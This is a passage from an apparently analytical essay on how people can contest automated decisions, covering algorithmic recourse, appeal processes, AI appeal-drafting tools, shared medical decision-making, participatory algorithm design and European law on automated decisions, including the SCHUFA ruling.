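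Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit data. For 50 people whom the model rated as risky, the actions that ordinary counterfactuals recommended took on average 39 per cent more effort than theirs with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another. The ordinary method recommended that a 32-year-old man wait six years, while theirs recommended that he apply the next year for a loan $800 smaller.

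Nobody acted on any of this advice, and the researchers themselves chose how to measure the effort each change would take. The method also needs the right causal equations. Wachter and colleagues had avoided causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and even harder to explain to the public. The applicant's new job is especially difficult to handle because it changes two features at once, and Karimi and colleagues left such actions for later work. Research on fitting recourse to individuals continues, for example in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026).

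### Why sound advice can still fail

Even advice based on the right causal model can go out of date, because lenders retrain their models regularly, for example after a recession. If the applicant spends two years paying off 5 of her debt and the bank has meanwhile raised the pass mark to 25, it will refuse her again. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the change gets the loan even if the model has since changed. A lender could fairly object to an open-ended promise, but it could put an expiry date on the offer.

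Barocas and colleagues list other ways such advice can mislead. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have spent five or more, so an applicant who waits too long could overshoot that range. Advice that helps her get the loan may also harm other parts of her life, for example if she turns down a job with better health insurance to protect her years of employment. And if the bank mentions only her income, she may not learn that it also counts years in the job until she has already changed jobs. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their flipsets and suggest adding a list of things that must not change.

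The bank also wants to make a profit. The changes that would get the applicant a loan at a high interest rate may differ from those that would get her one at a low rate. If the bank chooses which changes to tell her about, it can choose those that lead to its most profitable loan, and she may never learn that she could have aimed for a cheaper one.

One remedy is to let her try changes on a screen and see the result of each. She knows her own circumstances, so the bank wouldn't have to ask about her health or family to give suitable advice. Barocas and colleagues warn that enough of these trials would reveal the model, which makes companies reluctant to offer them. This seems a weak excuse for withholding the trials when the model is a formula with three features, but a stronger one when it cost millions to build or fraudsters would like to study it.

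More basically, recourse takes the rule for granted. The woman with the broken boiler could receive an accurate counterfactual, that her benefit would have continued if her sister had not sent her €900. The change is small, and she could make it by refusing her sister's help next time. But the benefit rules allow her to borrow money, so the agency was wrong to stop the payment. Ji makes the related criticism that recourse usually starts only after somebody has fixed the target, such as admission or credit, and does not address how people came to want it.

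### Checking the facts

Contestability lets the decision subject dispute the result instead of adapting to it. Facts are usually the easiest thing to dispute, and Wachter and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for this too. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have passed with a debt of 5, and she already owes 5, she will see that its records are wrong.

But a counterfactual about her income would hide the same mistake. So the interface should show her every piece of data that went into the score, with its source and date, and let her mark an entry as wrong and attach a document. For a benefit, it should also keep the payment going while somebody checks. None of this requires explaining the model. The woman with the boiler would see "€900, undeclared income", change it to "loan", and attach her sister's letter.

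A correction also has to reach the source of the error. If the wrong debt came from a credit agency and the bank corrects only its own copy, the next lender will refuse her for the same reason. The screen should tell her who supplied the entry and whether the bank has passed on the correction.

### Challenging the rule

Sometimes the data are correct but the rule is bad. The applicant might argue that counting years in the current job penalises people who change jobs to look after a child. To argue this, she needs to know why the bank uses that feature, and neither a counterfactual nor a flipset gives the reason. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) proposes explanations that would also cover the reasons for building and using the system.

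Lyons and colleagues studied what people think contestability should involve. In 2019 the Australian government proposed a set of ethical principles for AI, one of which was that people must be able to challenge an algorithm that affects them. The researchers analysed the 65 of 116 published responses that discussed contesting decisions or getting redress. Most of the 65 came from academics and companies, so the people most often judged by such systems had little say.

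The respondents disagreed about whether contestability is valuable in itself or only as a means to fairness and accountability, but they agreed that it should protect individuals. Most had in mind the procedures that already exist for human decisions, such as an internal review followed by an ombudsman or a court. They also generally wanted people to receive redress, such as a new decision or compensation. None described in detail how a person would start a challenge, for example by pressing a button or writing a letter.

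Several respondents warned against relying on individuals to find the faults. A rejected applicant can't see whether the bank rejects most people from her suburb, and she has no practical way to examine the training data. These respondents wanted groups to be able to bring a case together, others to be able to contest a decision on a person's behalf, and independent bodies to inspect the systems. Some also raised problems with human review, including tired or biased reviewers. A large Australian bank pointed out that a human who remakes a decision may not reach the same result twice.

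Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, go further into how to build a system that people can contest. From a review of earlier research, they draw five features:

- safeguards that limit what the system can do by itself
- controls for correcting or overriding a decision, or for adding information to it
- explanations of how the system behaves
- a way to request human review
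- tools that let decision subjects or outsiders inspect the system

The framework also includes six practices for developers, such as openly debating the data and modelling choices before the system is in use and testing it afterwards. A bank that held such a debate might hear the objection about parents before it had refused any of them. The paper presents the framework as a starting point, and it had not yet been tested in a working system.

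Alfrink and colleagues also report the legal scholar Claudio Sarra's argument that a human in the loop isn't enough unless the decision subject and whoever controls the decision exchange arguments. This sets a standard for the last step, the new decision. The bank should answer the applicant's point, and "we have reviewed your case and our decision stands" doesn't do that. It should also tell her what it has changed, what it has not, and where she can go next. The reviewer should be someone who can change the result and did not make the first decision.

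### What experiments on appeals have found

The loan experiment in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) gives some support to this emphasis on challenge, because a chance to contest the decision made more difference than human oversight. People who felt better informed, or who thought better of the procedure, also tended to see the decision as fairer overall. The experiment showed no sign that the two together had an extra effect.

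The participants' comments show why such interfaces are hard to design. Participants wanted to understand the decision, but too much information could overwhelm them. They wanted a human involved but also wanted a quick answer. They wanted the bank to consider personal circumstances while treating everyone consistently.

An earlier experiment on social media found less benefit. In 2020 Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against moderation decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none made people feel more in control or think the decision was fairer or more trustworthy. In their appeals, many people went beyond the decision and objected to the use of automation or to moderating such content at all. People can't raise these objections on a form that only lets them say which fact is wrong.

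The two experiments differ in setting and design, so it's hard to say why only one found a benefit. Perhaps people expect more from a bank's appeal process than from a social network's. *What's the Appeal?*, a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues, found that people choosing between appeal processes preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a prompt result. They also thought that a fair process was one likely to give them a favourable outcome.

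None of these experiments measured whether appeals corrected mistakes. A bank could find out by having experts recheck a sample of its refusals, including those that nobody contested. If they find as many mistakes among the uncontested refusals as among the contested ones, the appeal process works mainly for people who know how to use it.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* that people want help contesting a decision as well as permission to contest it. They want to make sense of the decision with others, get support in challenging it, and know who is responsible for what. An interface could give an adviser's telephone number or let the applicant share her file with a friend or a union. But people who need help with a letter increasingly ask a chatbot.

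### AI advocates

The best-known early example is DoNotPay, a chatbot that Joshua Browder launched in 2015 to help drivers contest parking fines. In 2016 he said it had overturned 160,000 of 250,000 fines in London and New York. The company later advertised a "robot lawyer" for many other disputes. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, accused the company of never testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

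Health insurance is a more promising use because few Americans contest a refusal. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, people insured through the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims in 2023, and insurers reversed the refusal in 44 per cent of those appeals. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public scheme for older people, patients and doctors appealed about 12 per cent of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and nearly 82 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

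Several tools now draft these appeals. Fight Health Insurance, created by the software engineer Holden Karau, is free for patients. Claimable, which has charged about $40 per appeal, has said that more than 80 per cent of its appeals succeed. That is close to the success rate for Medicare Advantage appeals in general, so it doesn't show that AI writes better appeals than people do. The comparison is rough, because the plans and treatments differ and people may bring their strongest cases to either route. The tools may help most by getting people to appeal at all, which would be a large benefit if even half of the uncontested refusals were wrong.

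Better evidence comes from real disputes over money with banks and other financial firms. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin analysed more than a million complaints that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, between 2015 and 2024. Complaints that seemed to be written with a language model were more likely to win relief, such as a refund. The researchers used a statistical method to allow for the possibility that people who use AI have stronger cases anyway. The software they used to detect AI writing makes mistakes.

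If firms grant a complaint more often when it describes the same problem more clearly, they were turning down some people with good cases because those people wrote badly. AI could help these people most. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models had helped write about 18 per cent of the text in such complaints by late 2024, with slightly more use in areas where people have less education. This suggests that the tools also reach people who would not have written a good letter on their own.

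Other inequalities may persist, since a person needs to have kept the refusal letter and her medical records, and to notice false statements in the draft. The researcher Damien Charlotin has catalogued hundreds of court cases in which someone filed AI-generated material with invented citations, and many of those people had no lawyer. An insurer that finds one invented study in an appeal has an excuse to distrust the rest. A patient also gives the tool her diagnosis and history, and the company that runs it may not owe her a lawyer's duty of confidentiality.

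Negotiation adds a further risk, because the result may depend on whose AI is better. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI agents bargain with each other over consumer goods. Agents running on stronger models got better deals, and some went over budget or accepted unreasonable terms. The applicant might ask an agent to negotiate a repayment plan with her bank, but the bank can probably afford a better agent. Hers should at least need her approval before it agrees to anything.

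Institutions already use software to refuse people quickly. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used it to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. An AI advocate lets the patient appeal with some of the same speed. But if appeals take very little effort to write, an insurer may receive far more than its staff can read, and may use software to answer them as well.

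Some researchers would design for this rather than try to prevent it. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* proposes systems that explain their reasoning step by step to people or other machines, and assess the objections they receive. Alfrink and colleagues describe a safeguard in which a second automated system, outside the deployer's control, checks each decision. If the two systems disagree, a human reviews the case or an automated procedure settles it.

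Automated checks of this kind could work well for disputes about facts. The applicant's software could show that she repaid a debt in March, and the bank's software could confirm it within a second. Many similar appeals could also reveal a bad rule, since 400 objections to the same way of averaging income are hard to dismiss as individual mistakes. But two systems trained on similar data may miss the same errors and agree on a wrong result. Comparing records also can't settle whether a bank should count a career break against a parent, and the parent may want to argue that with whoever wrote the rule.

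## Can the people affected share in the decision?

The parent could have had that argument earlier if the bank had asked parents about the rule before using it. People can share in a decision by taking part in their own case or by helping to write the rule for every case. Doctors have long experience of involving patients in decisions about their own care. Experiments that let people help write an algorithm's rules are newer and mostly small.

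### Deciding with a doctor

Suppose a woman with a badly worn knee sees a surgeon. *Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) divides the conversation they should have into three steps. In "choice talk", the surgeon tells her that there is more than one reasonable treatment. In "option talk", he describes surgery and the alternatives, with their harms and benefits, perhaps using a leaflet that sets them side by side. In "decision talk", he helps her work out what matters most to her and choose accordingly. She may go home and talk to her family before she decides. A 2017 revision, described in *From consultation to choice*, begins with "team talk", in which the doctor invites the patient to work on the decision with him.

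Elwyn and colleagues want these steps to "confer agency", meaning the capacity to act independently and choose freely. A patient who has never heard of an alternative can't choose it. But Elwyn and colleagues warn that patients can feel abandoned if a doctor leaves the whole decision to them. They cite 86 randomised trials in which patients who used tools that explain the options were better informed, more confident and more involved. Many doctors say they already share decisions, though surveys of patients suggest that most don't.

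### When the ranking comes first

AI fits most easily into option talk, where it can estimate what each treatment would do for a particular patient. It causes more trouble when it ranks the treatments. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which specialists at a New York cancer hospital helped to train, sorted treatments into green, amber and red, and ranked them by how long patients survived without disease. A doctor could still discuss the list with the patient, but the ranking was already based on the assumption that she wanted to live as long as possible, whatever the side effects.

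Suppose chemotherapy would give a woman 24 months, ten of them with severe side effects, and a milder treatment would give her 18 months, only one of them bad. If a bad month is worth *w* of a good one to her, the treatments are worth

chemotherapy = 14 + 10*w*

milder treatment = 17 + *w*

Chemotherapy is better for her only if *w* is more than a third. A system that ranks by survival sets *w* to 1 for everyone. A better tool would let her give her views on side effects before it ranked the treatments, and would update the ranking if her views changed.

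A ranking is only advice, but the woman would have to argue against a treatment marked green, and her doctor may be as reluctant to depart from the ranking as a benefits officer is to depart from a label.

Even a system with the right goal can be hard to use. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* imagines Alice, who wants to live longer so that she can see her granddaughter born. Her doctor, Bob, has a system trained to maximise years of life, which seems to suit her. But if chemotherapy won't keep her alive until the birth, she may prefer to be comfortable. To decide whether to follow the system, Bob needs to know its reasons as well as what it maximises, so that he and Alice can compare those reasons with hers.

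### Two trials with knee patients

A clinic in Texas has tested an AI decision aid on people considering a knee replacement. In *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 201 patients to the full tool or to its educational material alone. The full tool also asked patients how much pain relief they wanted, whether they could take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk they would accept. It then estimated each patient's chances of benefit and complications, using a model trained on data from more than 700,000 people who had had the operation.

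Patients with the full tool scored 84.4 out of 100 for the quality of the decision process, compared with 71.4 for the others. They felt less conflicted, regretted their decisions less after six to nine months, and were more likely to get the treatment they had said they wanted (91 per cent compared with 76). Appointments took about a minute and a half longer, though this could be due to chance.

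But the groups scored almost the same, 25.6 and 25.0, on a separate questionnaire about how much the clinic had listened to patients and used what mattered to them. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues' *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (2021), an earlier trial of the same tool with 129 patients, had found more shared decision-making. The 2025 researchers suggest that the questionnaire may be too general to detect what the tool changed.

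Neither score isolates what the AI contributed, because the control group in the larger trial received no predictions and no questions about preferences. Three questions on paper might have produced much of the benefit. The patients also knew which group they were in. After six to nine months, those who had used the full tool rated their knees at 69.5 out of 100, and the others at 47. A better conversation seems unlikely to explain all of that difference.

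The tool also gives a personal forecast for surgery but only general information about physiotherapy and other alternatives, so a patient may give more weight to surgery.

### Guessing what a patient would have chosen

An unconscious patient can't take part in discussions about their treatment. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman who is in a persistent vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. In many countries, relatives in this position are supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. According to Earp and colleagues, relatives guess the patient's wishes only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is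 best, and many find the responsibility agonising.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a "patient preference predictor" to 2007 and the first formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested asking many people which treatments they would want in various situations, and finding out how the answers vary with characteristics such as age, religion and education. A statistical model could then estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that a patient's wishes may differ from those of most similar people.

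Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised version, a language model trained further on the woman's emails, social media posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. Her family could then ask it what she would want. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a 2026 reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say they have not yet finished a prototype.

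The nearest thing so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland and methods older than language models. Its predictions were right up to 70.6 per cent of the time, which its developers describe as equal to or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. A correct record of someone's wishes can also go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to predict.

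Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises a dilemma for the personalised version. If the woman once told a friend in a message that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family should read the message itself, because training a model on it discards the date and any sign that she was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will imitate her style but fill the gap with what other people tend to say, and her family may mistake the result for her own view. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search for the woman's own statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources.

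This design is better for most cases, and it resembles giving a reviewer evidence instead of a verdict. But the dilemma leaves out intermediate cases, where dozens of small remarks point the same way and none is decisive. Relatives may misread such remarks too. A model's summary could help them, provided they can check it against what she wrote.

A more basic objection is that a prediction is not a choice. Annoni's *It is not about autonomy* (2024) argues that respecting a patient's autonomy involves more than delivering the "right" treatment. If a model could predict with 99 per cent accuracy whether a conscious patient would agree to an operation, a surgeon who relied on it and operated without asking her would wrong her, even if she would have said yes.

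Earp and colleagues can fairly answer that nobody can ask the woman in a vegetative state, and that her husband's guess isn't her choice either. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what a patient would have decided from the moral claim that doctors should therefore do it. A model can help only with the factual question. Annoni thinks such tools may still be worth building because they could honour a patient's identity and relieve her family of some of the burden.

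These models might be most useful before a patient loses consciousness. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that the model draft an advance directive, a statement of the treatment a person would want in future. The patient could correct the draft while she is still able to, and her doctors would later be following her own decision.

### From the case to the rule

Shared decision-making works in medicine because doctor and patient both want what is best for the patient and have more than one reasonable option. In a benefits claim, however, the claimant's wish to be paid is not a reason to pay her, and an officer can't let her choose whether she is eligible. They could share some smaller decisions, such as how fast she repays a debt. But any say in what counts as income has to come when the agency writes the rule, before she has a result to appeal against.

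WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues presented in 2019, is the best-known attempt to give people a say in decisions that affect them. Lee's team worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food to organisations such as food pantries. Always choosing the nearest pantry saves volunteers time but may leave poorer districts with less food.

Each participant first built a model of her own priorities. She looked at pairs of possible recipients, which differed in things like travel time and local poverty, and said which should get the donation. Software then looked for the weights that best explained her answers. In a simplified version, her model might be

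score = poverty rate − *b* × minutes of driving

If she would drive 10 minutes further to reach a district where the poverty rate is 10 points higher, *b* must be less than 1. If she would not drive 20 minutes further for the same difference, *b* must be more than 0.5. More comparisons narrow the range. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then choose the model that represented them better.

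When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes as a positional voting method. With three options, a model's top choice gets two points, its second choice one, and its last choice none.

| Recipient | Volunteer's model | Pantry manager's model | Staff member's model | Total |
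|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pantry across town | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Distant pantry in the poorest district | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The pantry across town wins, although only one of the three models ranked it first. But if the volunteer's vote counted four times, the nearby pantry would win by 8 points to 7. Somebody therefore has to decide how much each group's votes count. Lee and colleagues asked the participants to decide this too, and they gave the charity's staff the largest share of the vote.

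*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), co-written by people who worked on the project, reports that the few dozen voters were volunteers, staff, and representatives of the organisations that give and receive food. That list does not include the people who eat the food. A pantry manager can speak for them on many points, but she may not know who missed a meal because the delivery came after closing time.

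Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt confident in their models and that the resulting algorithm distributed donations more fairly. Building it also led the charity's staff to notice inconsistencies in their own decisions. The system recommended recipients to the staff, who still made the final choice. Everyone involved also broadly shared the goal of getting food to hungry people. A lender and its applicants, or a benefits agency and its claimants, would probably find it much harder to agree on how to count the votes.

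### Juries of simulated people

People often disagree about which comments are offensive. A content moderation model trained in the usual way follows the majority, so it can overrule the group that a comment insults. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of whose view counts explicit.

Gordon and colleagues start with comments that people from different groups have already labelled, and train a model to predict how each of those people would label a new one. The operator then sets the make-up of a jury, for example by reserving half the seats for women. The software randomly selects labellers who fit, predicts each juror's verdict and averages the verdicts. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median of the averages, so that one unusual jury can't decide the result. The operator can also see how the jurors split. When the researchers asked moderators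 of online communities to compose juries, the moderators' choices changed 14 per cent of the outcomes.

The jurors take no part in this. A woman who once labelled a batch of comments may have her vote predicted years later on comments she has never seen, for a jury she doesn't know about. The objection that a prediction is not a choice applies here as much as in the hospital. Participants in Pittsburgh could at least inspect their models and reject them, whereas in jury learning the operator chooses the jury and decides what to do with its verdict.

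### Finding a statement a group can accept

The Habermas Machine also uses predictions, but it lets people respond. Researchers at Google DeepMind named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that political decisions get their legitimacy from free and reasoned discussion. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), 5,734 people in the UK took part in the experiments in April and May 2023.

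Members of a small group write their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts several statements that might express the group's view, and a second model predicts how much each member would like each draft. The system treats these predictions as votes and shows the group the winning draft. Members then criticise it, and the system writes a new version that takes account of the criticism, including objections from the minority.

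*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest advantage, since 50 per cent would mean no difference, but a machine, unlike a human mediator, can run thousands of groups at once.

Accepting a statement is also weaker than believing it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which may be a clear account of what they still disagree about. Such an account would often be more useful than a statement they all agree with. Suppose five people discuss whether loans from relatives should count as income, and only one of them has ever claimed benefits. They might all accept that "the agency should treat family help fairly", but this wouldn't tell the woman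 who has claimed benefits whether her sister's €900 should count.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's criticism that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never meant discussion to be steered towards agreement. It also reports Palomo Hernández's point that choosing what the machine optimises, and how it combines opinions, already means choosing a view of what discussion is for.

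No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment yet. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the machine will find common ground only among the people who take part. Participation is also limited by the time it takes to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This could bring in the views of people who lack that time, but they would again depend on a prediction of what they would have said.

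### Who is asked, and about what

Organisers often invite people who speak for those affected instead of the people themselves. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of software in public services, drew its participants from municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil-society groups, chosen for their expertise and their understanding of how such systems affect citizens. Ombudsmen can see patterns across many complaints, but they may never hear some of what claimants know, such as how often relatives lend each other money for repairs. An agency that wants to hear this from claimants could pay them for their time and hold the meeting outside their working hours.

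Inviting people to take part achieves little if the deployer can ignore the result. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, described a "ladder" of citizen participation with eight rungs. She classed informing, consulting and placating people as tokenism, because officials keep the power to decide. Citizens have real power over the outcome only on the top three rungs, from partnership to citizen control. By her standard, most of these projects stop at consultation. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* proposes that many people contribute parts of an AI system, but it says that its authors assembled and ran everything centrally, and that this "does not implement collective governance".

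*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process higher up the ladder, in which a committee of citizens helped decide which projects received funding. The process builds on the Method of Equal Shares, which divides a budget equally among the voters. If 50 people share €100,000, each has €2,000 to spend. A €10,000 project gets funded if its supporters can cover the cost together, for example if ten of them pay €1,000 each. Before the algorithm ran, the committee also set some of its parameters by defining what the projects should achieve. Afterwards each member received a receipt showing what her share had paid for. Participants in a consultation can seldom see what their input achieved, and *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people who are consulted again and again without a tangible result may tire of it.

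Participation can also make it look as if people approve of a system they would have refused. Mona Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in 2020. WeBuildAI asked participants which pantry should get the food, and probably nobody involved objected to having an algorithm suggest one. But suppose a benefits agency showed claimants pairs of cases and asked which looked more suspicious. The agency could use their answers to set the weights in a fraud score, and truthfully say that claimants had helped design it. A claimant who thinks the agency shouldn't score people at all couldn't say so by choosing between two cases.

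She could refuse to take part. *Power to the People?* (2022) notes that abstaining can itself be a form of participation. But software that learns from people's answers can't learn from her refusal, so it counts only if the organisers record it and have agreed beforehand to stop the project if enough people refuse. The same paper mentions Turkopticon, a tool for low-paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They use it to rate the people who hire them, and they didn't need an invitation from Amazon to do so.

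An institution can consult people about a decision without getting their consent. Boston's school district asked families which school hours they preferred, and researchers at MIT then built an algorithm to set new start times across the city. When the district announced the schedule in December 2017, many parents found that their children's school day would start or end hours earlier than before. They had to protest to reject the schedule, and the district dropped it within weeks.

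## What rights does the law give people subject to automated decisions?

The Boston parents could protest together because many families received the same bad news at once. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of a score usually faces the decision alone, so she needs rights she can use by herself.

Laws differ widely in the rights they give people subject to automated decisions. For example, suppose a delivery company's software gives a courier a dismissal score of 87 out of 100 and recommends ending her contract. Her manager, who could refuse, looks at the score and clicks "approve" within thirty seconds. The manager has formally made the decision, but in some places the law requires more than that.

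### The French law of 1978

France had one of the earliest rules on automated decisions. Parliament adopted it on 21 December 1977, and it became law the following month. The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), begins with the principle that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty.

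Article 2 applies this principle to decisions that involve assessing someone's behaviour. Courts may not base such a decision on automated processing that defines a person's profile or personality, and officials and companies may not base one solely on such processing.

The text gives no separate reason for Article 2, but its wording suggests that Parliament wanted to stop a profile from replacing an assessment of how a person behaves. A computer could still work out a pension from a person's age and contributions, because that involves no such assessment. Parliament's apparent concern is close to the philosophers' complaint that a machine treats a person as a thing or judges her by what others did.

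The rule for courts is stricter because it lacks the word "only". A judge who based a sentence partly on a COMPAS score would probably break it, even if he also studied the file for a week. This avoids arguments about how carefully the judge considered the case. But it also stops French judges from basing decisions on a good model, even if one could help them jail fewer people needlessly, as the New York bail study suggests.

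The looser rule would apply to the courier's employer. Her dismissal would be lawful only if it had some basis besides the profile. Her manager looked only at the score, so it's hard to say what that basis would be.

France has kept the distinction between court decisions and other decisions. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) reworded both rules to match newer European terms but still let only decisions outside the courts rest partly on a profile. In a reply to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the justice ministry cited the rule for courts as a limit on tools that analyse published judgments.

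Article 3 of the 1978 law also gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind an automated result used against them. If a person disputed an entry in a file, the organisation usually had to prove that the entry was right. It also had to pass any correction on to others who had received the incorrect entry.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

A European directive of 1995 spread a similar rule to other countries, and the GDPR replaced that directive in 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

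A company may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if European or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Even then, she must at least be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about her health or ethnic origin.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 bans such decisions or only lets people object to them, one of four disputes that De Cooman identifies in a study of the article. The EU's highest court has settled this dispute by calling Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it. A regulator can therefore act against a company even if its couriers don't know about the GDPR.

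Another of the four disputes is about the word "solely". In *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, barristers at Cloisters describe this as a long-standing concern. If any human click were enough to exempt a decision from Article 22, a company could avoid the ban as easily as Green fears, and the courier would lose the safeguards that come with it.

Europe's data protection authorities issued guidelines through their joint advisory body, the Groupe de travail «Article 29», titled *Lignes directrices relatives à la prise de décision individuelle automatisée* (2018). Under these guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view of Uber's reviewers.

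By this standard, the courier's dismissal looks solely automated. Her manager had the authority to refuse, and may have been competent, but he considered only one number. The company would then need an exception. It would struggle to show that automation was necessary for the contract, because the manager could have opened her file. Her consent would be doubtful too, because European regulators generally think employees can't freely refuse their employer. So the dismissal would probably be unlawful.

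Suppose instead he had spent ten minutes reading a file in which the software had highlighted every late delivery. The guidelines set no minimum time, and a court might well accept this as a real review. Experiments on human oversight suggest he might still have followed a bad score, but the legal test depends more on how he reached the decision than on whether his review caught any mistakes.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which companies may automate decisions. The new wording would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. A bank could then more easily defend instant loan decisions, which many applicants would welcome. But the courier would lose her best argument against the company, that her manager could have read the file instead. The existing wording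 continues to apply unless the European Parliament and the member states agree to change it.

### When the score is the decision

Companies can also avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. One firm calculates a score and says it decides nothing, while another makes the decision and says a human was involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

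A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

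The Court found that all three conditions of Article 22 were met. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated this probability automatically. The score also had a significant effect, since according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that when a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

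It also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA wouldn't have made a decision. She could perhaps demand one from the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. Each firm could refer her to the other, and neither would have to explain the score that led to the refusal.

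The ruling deals convincingly with firms that divide a decision between them. Having a human at the bank no longer exempts the credit agency from the rules on automated decisions if that human almost always follows the score. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result rests on a factual finding about how the lender used the score. The Court did not say whether the rules would still apply to the agency if banks refused 70 per cent of people with low scores instead of nearly all of them.

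This gives companies an incentive to have staff overrule scores more often, even if their decisions become less accurate as a result. A bank that did so could weaken the legal case for calling the score a decision.

If managers approve nearly every recommendation, the courier could argue that her score was the decision. Her case would be closest to OQ's if the delivery company bought its scores from a specialist firm. If the company calculated them itself, it would hold all the information she needs, so the Court's worry that two firms could each hold the other responsible would not arise. A judge might then go back to asking what the manager did in his thirty seconds.

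OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the Court ruled in December 2023. The ruling did not get her the loan, and SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score. The case then went back to Germany, where the referring court had serious doubts that national law validly authorised such scoring.

### What the company must explain

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian operator had refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

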